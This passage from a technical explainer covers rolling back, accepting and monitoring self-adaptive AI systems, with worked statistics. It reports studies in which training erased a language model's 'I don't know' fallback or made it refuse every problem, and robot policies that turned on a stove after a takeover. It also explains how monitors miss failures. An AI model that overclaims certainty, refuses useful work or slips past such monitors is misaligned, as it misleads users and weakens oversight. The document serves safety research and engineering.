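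The guidance also warns against returning to the previous version if the adaptation repaired a serious flaw. Suppose an update taught the delivery robot to recognise white canes, which the previous version ignored. If the new version needs too many rescues, going back would reduce the rescues but endanger blind pedestrians. The guidance concludes that every system should also have a safe state. Unless somebody has recorded which stored versions have serious known flaws, the switch will treat a version that the maker withdrew for good reason as a baseline.

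ARC3-2 is guidance, and the club does not yet consider its objectives "proven through use". Their justification is still more theoretical than practical, although several projects have applied them.

### Saving and checking a version

A complete save includes everything that affects present behaviour or the next update. For a neural network, that means the state of the training program as well as the weights. Many training methods use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. If 90% carries over and the engineers restore the weights but not the momentum, the weights will move a further 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9 times the last step, in the direction the engineers had just abandoned, even if the new data produce no updates of their own. Learning also has to stop during restoration. In the aircraft example, resetting the gain to 0.5 while the faulty rule keeps running gives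 only another 94 minutes of straight flight.

An agent's memory should be saved and restored along with its weights. The agents that became less safe after taking notes on harmless tasks had not changed their weights, so restoring the weights would not have made them safer. Each note needs a date and a version so that the system can remove notes made after the state it is restoring was saved.

Settings and interfaces are easy to forget because they may belong to other systems. Knight Capital's failure shows how returning to old software can do damage when they are forgotten. Knight was installing new code on eight servers that handled customers' orders, but one server did not receive it. The new code changed the meaning of a flag on those orders that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, which quotes the regulator's findings,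 reports that the seven updated servers processed the orders correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg then sent orders to the market continuously because an earlier change had moved the function that counted completed trades.

Staff looked for the fault while trading continued. SiliconANGLE (2013) reports that they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the flag kept arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The old software had presumably been harmless as long as nobody set the flag. Knight's system was not self-adaptive, but a self-adaptive system can fail in the same way if it restores its own code while the programs around it keep using the new message format.

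A checksum and a built-in test can catch a bad restoration. The checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, shows whether the stored copy has changed. The test then runs the restored system on stored inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects such standard methods to detect failed adaptations, and they work equally well for reversions. Neither check would necessarily have helped Knight, because its old code was intact. To catch a failure like Knight's, the test inputs have to include messages in the form that other systems are sending now.

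### Transferring control

With two running copies of the system, one can adapt or load the old version while the other does the work. Software can then switch between them at a convenient time without a noticeable gap, and the spare copy helps if hardware fails. With only one copy, the system has to stop work first. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that a car might wait to change until it is stationary with the parking brake on, the engine off and nobody inside, or until it is in a designated place such as the owner's garage. Some cars might then go a long time without a chance to change, so the designers have to plan for that.

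These precautions suit a planned change. A reversion in an emergency has to happen while the system is moving, and a sudden switch can do harm of its own. Take the water heater, and ignore the rate-of-change term. Its controller sets the power as

*u* = *pe* + *qS*

where *e* is the current temperature error, *S* is the accumulated past error, and *p* and *q* are gains. Suppose the adapted gains are *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.05, the error is 2 °C and *S* is 80. The power is 2 + 4 = 6 kilowatts. If the baseline gains are *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2 and the baseline inherits the same *S*, the power jumps to 1 + 16 = 17 kilowatts. The solution is to give the baseline a different starting value, *S* = (6 − 1)/0.2 = 25, so that it also starts at 6 kilowatts and then moves at its own pace.

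Another solution is to fade from one controller to the other. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) calculates the combined command as *W*₁ times the advanced controller's output plus *W*₂ times the baseline's. In the classical Simplex architecture, the weights jump from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. The paper proposes changing them dynamically to avoid the jolt. Mixing commands makes sense for temperatures but can be dangerous for steering. If the adapted policy steers 20 degrees left to pass a bollard and the baseline steers 20 degrees right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. The proof for the baseline does not cover mixtures. Fading also takes time. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres during a one-second fade, so the switch has to begin that much further from the edge of the recoverable region.

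The last step is to confirm that the reversion worked. At Knight, this would have meant checking which version every server was running and whether the flood of orders had stopped. The Safety Critical Systems Club recommends keeping a vehicle in its safe area until the adaptation is complete and confirmed. The same caution makes sense when returning to old software.

### What reversion cannot undo

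Restoring a program does not undo what it has already done. Knight traded more than 397 million shares, acquired several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC. Reverting perfectly to working software would still have left Knight with the shares it had already bought. Similarly, GPT-4o's users could have acted on bad advice before OpenAI withdrew the update. When a system's actions are hard to reverse, limiting how much it can do before somebody checks is more useful than reverting it quickly.

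People also adjust to the system's behaviour. The Safety Critical Systems Club advises developers to consider the cumulative effect of all adaptations since users last had training or certification, and a reversion is one more change for those users. The robot's neighbours may adjust too. If café staff have stopped moving their tables because the robot now steers around them, the old policy will meet more blocked pavements than it did in its tests. It may then need rescue on more than 2% of trips, even with all its original weights restored.

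### When training removes the fallback

Some systems keep the fallback behaviour inside the model that adapts. For instance, a language model can learn to answer "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. The model itself can detect when it needs the fallback, but further training can remove the behaviour.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in two small language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models were trained on mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, making 32 attempts at each. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" something in between. Each problem included an instruction to use one of five degrees of caution. In the method that lost the fallback, the reward for "I don't know" was a fraction of the model's current success rate, and the fraction was higher for more cautious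 instructions. This should have kept the fallback worth choosing on hard problems as the model improved.

In the smaller model, the share of fallback responses fell below 0.5% around step 260 and stayed negligible for the rest of the 1,500 steps. In the larger model, it rose to about 30%, then fell below 0.5% around step 850. Over the last 50 steps, the larger model fell back on fewer than 0.1% of attempts and was wrong on about 57%. Anyone who checked the larger model while its fallback rate was near 30% would have had no reason to worry.

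A small calculation suggests why the behaviour did not return. Let *s* and *f* be the probabilities of success and fallback on one problem, and *c* the reward for fallback, so that the average reward is *J* = *s* + *cf*. In the simplest model, with one adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, a training step changes the score for fallback in proportion to

*f*(*c* − *J*)

If fallback earns a higher reward than the average attempt, its score rises in proportion to the fallback rate, *f*. For the same difference in reward, the rise is a hundred times smaller at a fallback rate of 0.3% than at 30%. Real training also works from samples. At a rate of 0.1%, 32 attempts have about a 3% chance of including any fallback, and training cannot reward a response that never occurs. Arora and colleagues prove more generally that the training signal fades as any one outcome becomes nearly certain.

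The same weakness can produce the opposite failure. With a fixed fallback reward of 0.4, the smaller model learned to answer "I don't know" to every training problem. It made no errors, but it was useless. The researchers' own method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − *c*) ln *s* + *c* ln(1 − *e*)

where *e* is the probability of an error. The logarithms keep the signal strong when success becomes rare. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger model's most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, with a loss of only 3.1 percentage points in success compared with the setting that rewarded success alone.

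GracefulRL protects the fallback only as long as training continues to reward it. With *c* = 0, the formula no longer separates a fallback from an error, so a later round that rewards only correct answers could remove the behaviour again. The experiment used small models and one kind of task, so the step numbers are not a guide to other systems. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to keep the fallback outside the weights that adapt, or at least to test it after every update on problems the model should decline.

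### Teaching a robot to stop

A robot must do more than say "I don't know", because it may be holding something. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements of a robot arm. In simulation, they let an ordinary policy begin a task and then transferred control to a policy trained not to perform it. Some of these policies never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on in nearly every trial after an early takeover and in every trial after a takeover midway. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding. A baseline may therefore be unsafe to switch to in the middle of a task if it has passed tests only from the start.

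The researchers' remedy, called SAFI, replaces every movement in recordings of the forbidden task with a command to stay still, keeping the gripper open or closed as it was. It then trains the policy on these edited recordings and on the original movements of permitted tasks. On average across three sets of tasks, the policy completed the forbidden task after 1.3% of takeovers, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and the researchers recorded no drops or falls. The best alternative on both measures, which taught the arm to return to its home position, completed the forbidden task after 11.6% of takeovers and had physical incidents in 4.1%.

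Both kinds of training were necessary. In the two sets of tasks where the researchers tested this, the system still completed the forbidden task at least 99.7% of the time when training omitted the stay-still examples. When training omitted the permitted tasks, success on them fell to zero. With both included, success on permitted tasks was 96.9% in one set and 93.1% in the other.

These results come from simulation, with one training run per policy. Holding still can also be unsafe, for instance if the object is unstable or the arm is already pressing against something. Liu and colleagues therefore included only tasks where a scripted hold (a fixed command to stop moving and keep the grip) worked from the takeover states. If an outside monitor can tell when to stop, the robot could run that script, which later training could not erode. A trained response is more useful when the policy itself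 must detect that a task is forbidden.

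## Can a harmful adaptation be caught before it takes effect?

Restoring working software cannot undo harm already done, such as Knight Capital's losses or a collision. It is safer to test a change while the baseline is still in control, and to keep the baseline unless the change passes. Deciding what counts as passing is the hard part, because a bad change can look good by luck in a short test.

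### The acceptance rule

A strict rule is to adopt a change only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is at least the baseline's performance. A 95% lower confidence bound is a number calculated from test results by a procedure that overshoots the true performance at most 5% of the time. A change that is worse than the baseline therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing. For failure rates, where lower is better, an upper bound on the new rate must not exceed the baseline's rate.

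Suppose the delivery robot's retrained policy needs six rescues in 400 test trips, a rate of 1.5%. That is too few trips to show that it matches the frozen policy, which needs rescue on 2% of trips. A policy that needs rescue on 3% of trips would need six or fewer rescues in 400 trips about one time in twenty, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the new policy's rate is about 3%. The maker should keep the old policy for now. If the new policy went on needing rescue on 1.5% of trips, it would take about 2,200 trips, with 33 rescues, to bring the upper bound down to 2%, even treating the frozen policy's 2% rate as exact.

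Cursor's test for Composer instead lets an update through unless there is a significant regression. If "significant" means statistically significant, this rule is risky with small samples. A robot policy with 12 rescues in 400 trips, or 3%, would pass, because a policy with a true rate of 2% would have 12 or more rescues in about 11% of such trials. Many self-evolving agents have had no statistical rule. *PACE* (2026) reviews systems that rewrite their own code, prompts or skills and reports that they keep changes based on a raw score. By that standard, the robot's 1.5% would have been good enough.

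Pairing the tests, so that both versions face the same conditions, makes the comparison more precise. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent runs its edited copy and the previous night's version on the same tasks with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix a simulation's chance events), then calculates the difference and its standard error. Suppose the robot's maker does this on 400 simulated trips. The old policy needs eight rescues, and the new one needs six, all on trips where the old one also failed. The standard error of the difference is 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.93 if the two policies had run on unrelated trips. The difference of 0.5 points is less than two standard errors, so the maker would need more trips to tell whether the new policy is better, but far fewer than without pairing.

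The same agent can also test only the first few steps of each task, which lets it cover many tasks in the time it would take to run a few in full. However, it would miss harm that appears only late in a task.

### Judging a new policy by old records

Testing the robot for 2,200 real trips would expose the public to an unproven policy. Importance sampling avoids this by estimating the new policy's performance from records of the baseline. The estimate from one recorded trip is

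*R* × *w*, where *w* = [*n*(*a*₁|*s*₁)/*b*(*a*₁|*s*₁)] × … × [*n*(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)/*b*(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)]

*R* is the trip's score, *s* is the situation at each of the *t* steps, and *a* is the action the baseline took there. The baseline chooses that action with probability *b* and the new policy with probability *n*. If the new policy is twice as likely as the baseline to produce a recorded sequence of actions, that trip counts double. With enough trips, the average of these estimates approaches the score the new policy would get if it were in control.

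The method needs a baseline that varies its actions at random and a record of the probability of each action. If the frozen policy never passes a café table on the road side, its records contain no information about what happens when it does.

Long tasks are the greater problem, because *w* is a product with one factor for every step. Suppose the baseline passes each obstacle on the left or right with equal probability, and the new policy goes left with probability 0.6. Each factor is then 1.2 or 0.8, with an average of 1 and an average square of 1.04. Over *t* independent choices, the variance of *w* is 1.04ᵗ − 1, which is 0.48 for 10 choices, about 50 for 100 and about 2,550 for 200. By a common approximation, 30,000 recorded trips would give an estimate about as precise as 590 trips with the new policy if each had 100 choices, and 12 if each had 200. A few trips with very large weights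 would dominate the estimate, even though the two policies differ only slightly at each step.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) showed in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* how to calculate a lower confidence bound on a policy's performance from importance-sampling estimates. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), they used this bound to decide whether to accept a new policy. The user chooses a minimum performance, usually the baseline's, and an acceptable error rate *δ*. The algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most *δ*.

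The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to search for a single promising candidate and keeps the rest to test that candidate once. If it instead tested two bad candidates on the same data and accepted either one that passed, its error rate could reach 2*δ*, and a real search considers far more than two candidates.

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound. The first assumes nothing about the shape of the data beyond known limits on the scores, so its guarantee is exact, but it is very cautious. The second, a *t*-test, assumes that the average estimate follows a bell curve. The third, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the average varies. In a trial on artificial data with a few very large values, as importance sampling produces, the first method made no errors in 100,000 attempts at each sample size, while the bootstrap erred at about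 the intended rate of 5%.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a small grid problem, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and an advertising problem with data from a large company. In the car problem, the cautious bound needed 900 recorded attempts to produce an improvement, or 400 with a search that stayed closer to the baseline. A version that updated repeatedly could improve with as few as 50 attempts when it used the bootstrap. It wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases in the car problem and never in the other two, while the allowed rate was 5%. The advertising result comes from only ten trials, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence. The repeated version also reused old test data, which the proof does not cover.

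All of these bounds assume that the future resembles the records, so a guarantee based on summer trips is only approximate in winter.

### One error budget for many changes

A self-adaptive system changes repeatedly. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over *k* rounds at no more than 2*δ*. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to min{1, *kδ*}. With *δ* = 0.05, the limit reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. A system that updates every five hours, as Composer can, would reach that point in just over four days.

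The remedy is to set a total error budget and divide it among the attempts. *SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, does this for self-modifying systems. It counts every attempt to confirm a change, including failed ones, because each is another chance for a bad change to pass by luck. As an illustration, a total budget of 5% could give attempt *k* an error level of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)). These levels never add up to more than 5%, however long the system runs. But the first attempt gets 2.5% and the twentieth only 0.012%, so the twentieth needs about three and a half times as much data to show an improvement of the same size.

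*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a budget of this kind with a paired test that stays valid however often the system checks the results. With an ordinary test, a system that checks after every trip and stops at the first favourable result will accept too many bad changes. The method also widens its margin when the baseline's results are drifting, and it corrects for the way an adopted edit changes the conditions under which the system then judges it. Töpfer's drones had this last problem with their waiting-time predictions.

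### Keeping the baseline where records are few

The methods described so far accept or reject a policy as a whole. The method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) changes the policy only where the records are plentiful. It counts how often the records contain each action in each situation. Wherever the count is below a chosen minimum, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. It can divide the remaining probability freely among the other actions.

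Suppose the robot's baseline responds to a parked bicycle by waiting with probability 0.5, passing on the building side with probability 0.3 and passing on the road side with probability 0.2. The records contain 200, 150 and 8 cases of these actions respectively, and an action needs at least 50 cases before its probability can change. Passing on the road side therefore keeps its probability of 0.2, even if all eight cases went well. The other 0.8 goes to whichever of the first two actions has the better estimated value. If that is passing on the building side, the robot now passes on that side with probability 0.8, passes on the road side with probability 0.2 and never waits.

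A variant allows the new policy to lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not to raise it. If the eight cases looked worse than the alternatives, the new policy would stop using the road side and always pass on the building side. The variant usually did better in the experiments, but the guarantee does not cover it.

The guarantee itself is weak at practical sizes. With confidence 1 − *δ*, the new policy's performance is below the baseline's by at most

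4*V*/(1 − *γ*) × √[(2/*N*) ln(2*SA* × 2^*S*/*δ*)] − *G*

where *S* and *A* are the numbers of situations and actions, *N* is the minimum count, *V* the highest possible score, *G* the improvement estimated from the records, and *γ* the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. One of the experiments used a grid with 25 cells and four actions, *V* = 1, *γ* = 0.95 and, in one version, *N* = 20. For *δ* = 0.05 the first term is then about 128, on a task where no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a minimum count of about 33 million. In practice researchers choose the minimum by trial. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used 10 because that seemed the best compromise in its experiments.

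The case for the method is therefore mainly experimental. On the grid, Laroche and colleagues generated records and trained policies 100,000 times, then averaged the worst 1% of results. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often learned a disastrous policy, sometimes even from large sets of records. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the records held only one or two examples, and a lucky result could make the learner overestimate an action. With the variant, even the worst 1% averaged above the baseline. The guaranteed version did slightly worse and fell below the baseline in some cases with a low minimum and only ten recorded attempts.

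The researchers also trained neural networks to steer a simulated helicopter. Exact situations rarely repeat in this task, so they estimated each count by adding up how similar the recorded situations were to the current one. Ordinary training made the helicopter perform worse than its baseline on average. With the minimum count set to 8 or more, the new method improved even the worst 10% of runs. Its caution is a disadvantage when the baseline is poor. In another experiment, ordinary learning outperformed it on small sets of records because almost any change was an improvement.

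Newer methods try to reduce the need for data or extend the approach. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment to learn more from the same records. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a shield, which blocks actions that are too likely to break a safety requirement, even if the average score is good. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note that most existing guarantees apply to fixed records and small, countable sets of situations. They prove that a policy improves steadily during online learning if each update stays close enough to the current policy. Their algorithm matched or beat established ones on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

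A system can also combine caution in individual situations with a test of the whole policy. The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) can abstain where it is unsure and use the baseline's choice instead. The system adopts the combined policy only if the lower confidence bound on its gain over the baseline is above zero. In more than 2,000 runs on artificial data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

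### A minimum for each situation

A new policy can do better on average but worse in one kind of situation. Under its frozen policy, the robot needs rescue on 1% of dry trips and 11% of icy ones, or 2% overall if a tenth of trips are icy. A new policy with rates of 0.5% and 15% would bring the overall rate down to 1.95%. It would pass a large enough test of the average, although it is clearly worse on ice.

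Objective ARC3-1 in the Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance is that inappropriate or unauthorised adaptations do not occur. One way to meet it is to list situations, set a minimum level of performance for each, including safety and security, and accept only adaptations that reach every minimum. The guidance compares this to regression tests for ordinary software and to the criteria for approving flight simulators. It warns that a suitable list will be harder to write in most fields other than aviation, which is unusually well understood, and that the list may have to change when the system or its surroundings do.

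Each situation needs enough test cases of its own. If a sound update has a 90% chance of passing the test for each situation, and the results are independent, it has only a 12% chance of passing all the tests when there are 20 situations. To reject fewer sound updates, the maker can run longer tests or set lower minimums, but lower minimums let more harmful updates pass.

Release tests also can't protect a system that learns continuously in service, because there is no point at which someone could test the next version. The Safety Critical Systems Club therefore treats such a system as a special case. Its protection has to be part of the learning process, for instance limits on what the system may try or a rule that makes it ask for help. If changes are collected into batches, as Cursor does, they can be tested before release.

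### Trial on a small share of use

Once a change has passed its tests, the maker can try it on a small share of real work before releasing it fully. Suppose the fleet makes 100,000 trips a month, and the new policy controls 5% of them, chosen at random. If 5% of its trips need a rescue instead of 2%, the trial causes about 150 extra rescues a month, compared with 3,000 for a full release. Both policies run in the same weeks, streets and weather, so the maker can compare them directly instead of relying on an old test rate, which could mislead in an icy month.

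A small trial can miss harm that depends on how many machines have changed. If only one of Töpfer's drones had used the new predictions, it would hardly have affected the queue at the charger, and the swings in charging might not have appeared. Increasing the share of machines that use the adaptation in several steps, with a comparison at each, is therefore safer than going straight from 5% to 100%.

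### Plans that must pass verification

If a system has a mathematical model of its task, it can calculate a plan's chance of success instead of estimating it from trials. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) applies this to plans written by language models. Each plan is an ordered list of rules, such as one that allows any move towards the goal that cannot slip into the path of a moving obstacle. Before each run, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the plan's worst-case probability of meeting each requirement on the new map. The system deploys the plan only if all requirements pass.

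In the paper's hypothetical running example, an agent has to reach the second of three goals before the third with probability at least 0.8. On a new map, the current plan's worst-case probability is 0.793, so the system rejects it. No stored plan passes either, so the language model writes a new one with a worst case of 0.822, which the system deploys and keeps for later. Although the current plan's shortfall is small, 0.793 is a calculated result with very tight error limits rather than an estimate from a few hundred trials, so that plan does miss the requirement in the model.

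In the experiments, plans by Claude Haiku 5.5, trained on small maps, passed on 91.3% of 42 unseen random maps. The best alternative, a reinforcement learning policy, passed on 77.0%. Checking a stored plan took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds for writing a new one. The system may also fail to find an acceptable plan. In a series of 36 Pac-Man games, it used stored plans for 23 and tried to write new ones for the other 13, but all the new plans failed verification. It postponed those 13 games rather than play them with an unverified plan, although it could have fallen back on a strategy calculated for each individual game.

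Arya and colleagues note that the guarantees hold only relative to the model. Suppose a plan depends on two risky moves that each succeed with probability 0.9 in the model. The plan then has a 0.81 probability of success, which is high enough to pass. If the true probability for each move is 0.88, the plan succeeds only 77% of the time, and the system should have rejected it.

### Why rare situations escape

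The robot crosses a tram line on only one trip in 10,000, so there is a 61% chance that the 5,000 trips of the monthly trial will include no crossing. Importance sampling cannot supply the missing crossings, because it only reweights trips the baseline has already made. A minimum for each situation protects people at tram lines only if tram lines are on the list, and a model checker accounts for them only if they are in the model. The Safety Critical Systems Club concedes that performance is harder to protect in rare situations. It expects developers to argue, with evidence, that the benefit in common situations justifies the remaining risk, and notes that safeguards elsewhere in the system can make that argument easier.

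Baseline bootstrapping comes closest to a solution, because the new policy copies the old one in situations with few records. But the robot has to count tram lines separately from painted lines. If it judges similarity from camera images, it could count hundreds of painted lines as tram lines and exceed the minimum number of records. The method can also miss a rare outcome in a common situation. If passing a table on the road side causes a collision once in 1,000 times, there is a 95% chance that 50 records of it include no collision.

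Stored examples and simulation can supply any number of rare situations, so the maker can test every update at a thousand tram lines. This works for dangers that somebody has thought of and can simulate faithfully. An update can pass every test before release and still have a serious flaw that other dangers would expose. Ruling out such a flaw by driving more test trips is impractical, because very rare failures would take too many trips to detect.

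## How can a running system tell that it is doing worse than before?

Once an adaptation is running, the monitor needs a signal that changes when behaviour gets worse and a rule for how much evidence justifies an alarm. It also has to allow for the possibility that the work has become harder and the baseline would do no better.

### Five signals

Outcomes are the most direct signal, because they are what the maker cares about. The delivery robot's outcomes include lost parcels, injuries and collisions. But serious outcomes are rare, and some are discovered weeks later or never. An agent that compiles a daily report may get no indication that a figure in it was wrong.

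Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so a monitor can detect an increase in them sooner. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate an AI system's risk continually, includes them among the things to monitor. If the robot brakes hard for a pedestrian on 2% of trips and hits one on 0.001%, a monitor can detect a doubling of hard braking after several hundred trips, but needs more than a million to detect a doubling of collisions. Near misses are a useful signal only while they rise and fall with accidents, and adaptation can change that relationship. A policy that learns to swerve instead of braking would brake hard less often but might hit more people.

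Human interventions, such as rescues and overrides, reach the monitor within minutes and may reveal problems that no designer thought to measure. But people intervene only when they notice a problem. The X-15's pilots usually could not feel that the gains were far from their critical values, and nobody rescues a robot that drives too close to traffic but doesn't get stuck.

The monitor can detect unusual inputs without delay, since it only has to compare the robot's camera images with those from the baseline's tests. However, this signal also reacts to harmless changes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. They tried several distortions, including blurring the digits and drawing a zigzag across them, but only moving the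 digits was consistently harmful, even though it looks the least serious to a person. Monitoring inputs also misses any adaptation that ruins the robot's behaviour on ordinary streets, because the images have not changed.

The last signal is disagreement with the baseline. The frozen policy can run on the same camera images without steering, while the monitor counts how often its action would have differed from the adapted policy's. This signal is also immediate, but a useful adaptation has to disagree with the baseline somewhere, so the maker cannot tell from the count which policy is better. The count also misses any fault that both policies share. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, base an alarm on disagreement between predictive models. They report few false alarms under harmless changes, on standard benchmarks and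 on a large set of hospital data.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) compared several kinds of monitor on the same failures. AI agents wrote programs for five tasks, along with checks meant to detect when something a program relied on had changed. The researchers then froze the programs and altered the environment, for instance by delaying an observation or changing what an action did. They counted a program as failed if it kept less than half of its original performance.

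The table covers programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of failures that the monitor missed. The second is the percentage of cases in which it raised an alarm although the program still worked after the change.

| Task | Program's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 52 / 23 | 7 / 11 | 5 / 69 |
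| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 18 / 58 |
| Managing servers | 64 / 13 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 52 |
| AppWorld (daily report) | 89 / 0 | not available | 61 / 40 |
| Craftax (survival game) | 0 / 32 | 25 / 7 | 0 / 100 |

The outcome rule raises an alarm when the number of successes in a run falls below half the program's normal average. The general monitor learns the usual ranges of recorded quantities from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when a run falls outside them. It catches most failures in three of the tasks, but it also raises an alarm for most of the harmless changes. The outcome rule looks best, partly because it measures nearly the same thing as the researchers' definition of failure. The rule cannot work in AppWorld, where the program gets no feedback on whether its report was correct. The Craftax figures are based on only eight failures.

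The programs' own checks were more useful than the table suggests. Comparing each check's results with its results in 20 normal runs, instead of applying a fixed rule, reduced the misses from 52% to 15%, 55% to 18% and 64% to 20% in the first three tasks. Missing alarms were also the main obstacle to recovery. When the researchers called Codex back after failures that had raised no alarm, without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest and all in server management and AppWorld.

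### Repeated looks at an ordinary test

Suppose the monitor counts rescues and applies an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. The chance of a false alarm is 5% if the maker runs the test once, after a number of trips fixed in advance. If the maker repeats it every month on that month's trips, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Testing all the trips so far, rather than just the latest month's, makes successive results overlap, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly. A false alarm still becomes almost certain with enough tests, because the surplus of rescues wanders at random and will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem with simulated data. A bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time kept to that rate when they calculated it once, but soon exceeded it when they recalculated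 it after each observation.

Monitors for products built on language models typically repeat a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window of data after every new observation, according to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026). In Li's experiments, this procedure raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams that did contain a change, 16 of its 60 "detections" came before the change.

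One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the looks, as some acceptance tests do. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this wastes much of the test's power because it ignores the overlap between successive looks.

### A running likelihood ratio

A better remedy goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. Suppose the baseline needs rescue on 2% of trips, and the maker wants to know if the adapted policy needs it on 4%. The monitor keeps a running number *L*, which starts at 1. After each trip it multiplies *L* by the probability of the result at a rate of 4%, divided by its probability at a rate of 2%. A rescue multiplies *L* by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and a clean trip multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. After *n* trips with *r* rescues,

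*L* = 2^*r* × (0.96/0.98)^(*n* − *r*)

The monitor raises an alarm when *L* reaches 100.

If the true rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1

*L* therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, plays a fair game, and stops if he reaches £100. His average holding stays at £1 and he can never have less than nothing, so his probability of reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100, however long he plays and however often anyone checks. The chance that the monitor *ever* raises a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, a result known as Ville's inequality.

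Logarithms make the delay easy to calculate. Each rescue adds 0.693 to ln *L*, each clean trip subtracts 0.0206, and the alarm comes at ln 100 = 4.605. At a true rate of 4%, the average change per trip is

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079

so detection takes roughly 580 trips. The robot needs about 12 more rescues in that time than the baseline would have needed. At a true rate of 20% the average change is 0.122, and detection takes about 38 trips, with about 7 extra rescues.

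Small deteriorations take far longer to detect. A rate of 3% needs about 5,800 trips, and below about 2.9% the logarithm falls on average, so the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. The rate in the numerator, here 4%, should therefore be set to the smallest deterioration worth acting on. Even a doubled rate takes a long time to detect when the event is rare. If collisions rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000 trips, the same method needs about 1.2 million trips.

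### A change that starts late

The running ratio works well if the harm begins when the test does, but a self-adaptive system may behave well for months before a bad update. While the rate is 2%, ln *L* falls by about 0.0063 per trip, so after 10,000 good trips it is about −63. If the rate then rises to 4%, ln *L* has to climb from there to the alarm threshold, and detection takes about 8,600 trips.

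The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. With *C* for the total and *x* for the latest trip's contribution (0.693 or −0.0206), the new total is

*C*′ = max(0, *C* + *x*)

and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 4.605. This is equivalent to starting a new likelihood-ratio test at every trip and following whichever has the most evidence of harm. The delay after a rise to 4% is then somewhat under 600 trips, however late the rise comes.

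The guarantee is weaker because every new start is another chance of a false alarm, so the test will certainly raise one eventually. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite Gary Lorden's 1971 result that if each test has at most a probability *δ* of ever raising a false alarm, the combined procedure runs for at least 1/*δ* observations on average before its first false alarm. With a threshold of 100, that guarantees an average of only 100 trips before a false alarm.

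The robot's test does much better than this minimum, averaging about 19,000 trips between false alarms by a standard approximation. One robot making 20 trips a day would take two and a half years to make that many, but a fleet that pooled 100,000 trips a month would have about five false alarms a month. Raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer and only doubles the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. The best threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm and a late alarm would each do.

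### Worse behaviour or harder conditions?

Both tests treat the baseline's 2% rescue rate as a fixed standard. In the icy month described earlier, with rescue rates of 5% for the adapted policy and 7% for the frozen one, the likelihood-ratio test would raise an alarm after about 300 trips even though the adapted policy was doing better. A fall in performance alone therefore doesn't show that the adaptation is harmful, and the monitor also needs an estimate of how the baseline would perform under current conditions.

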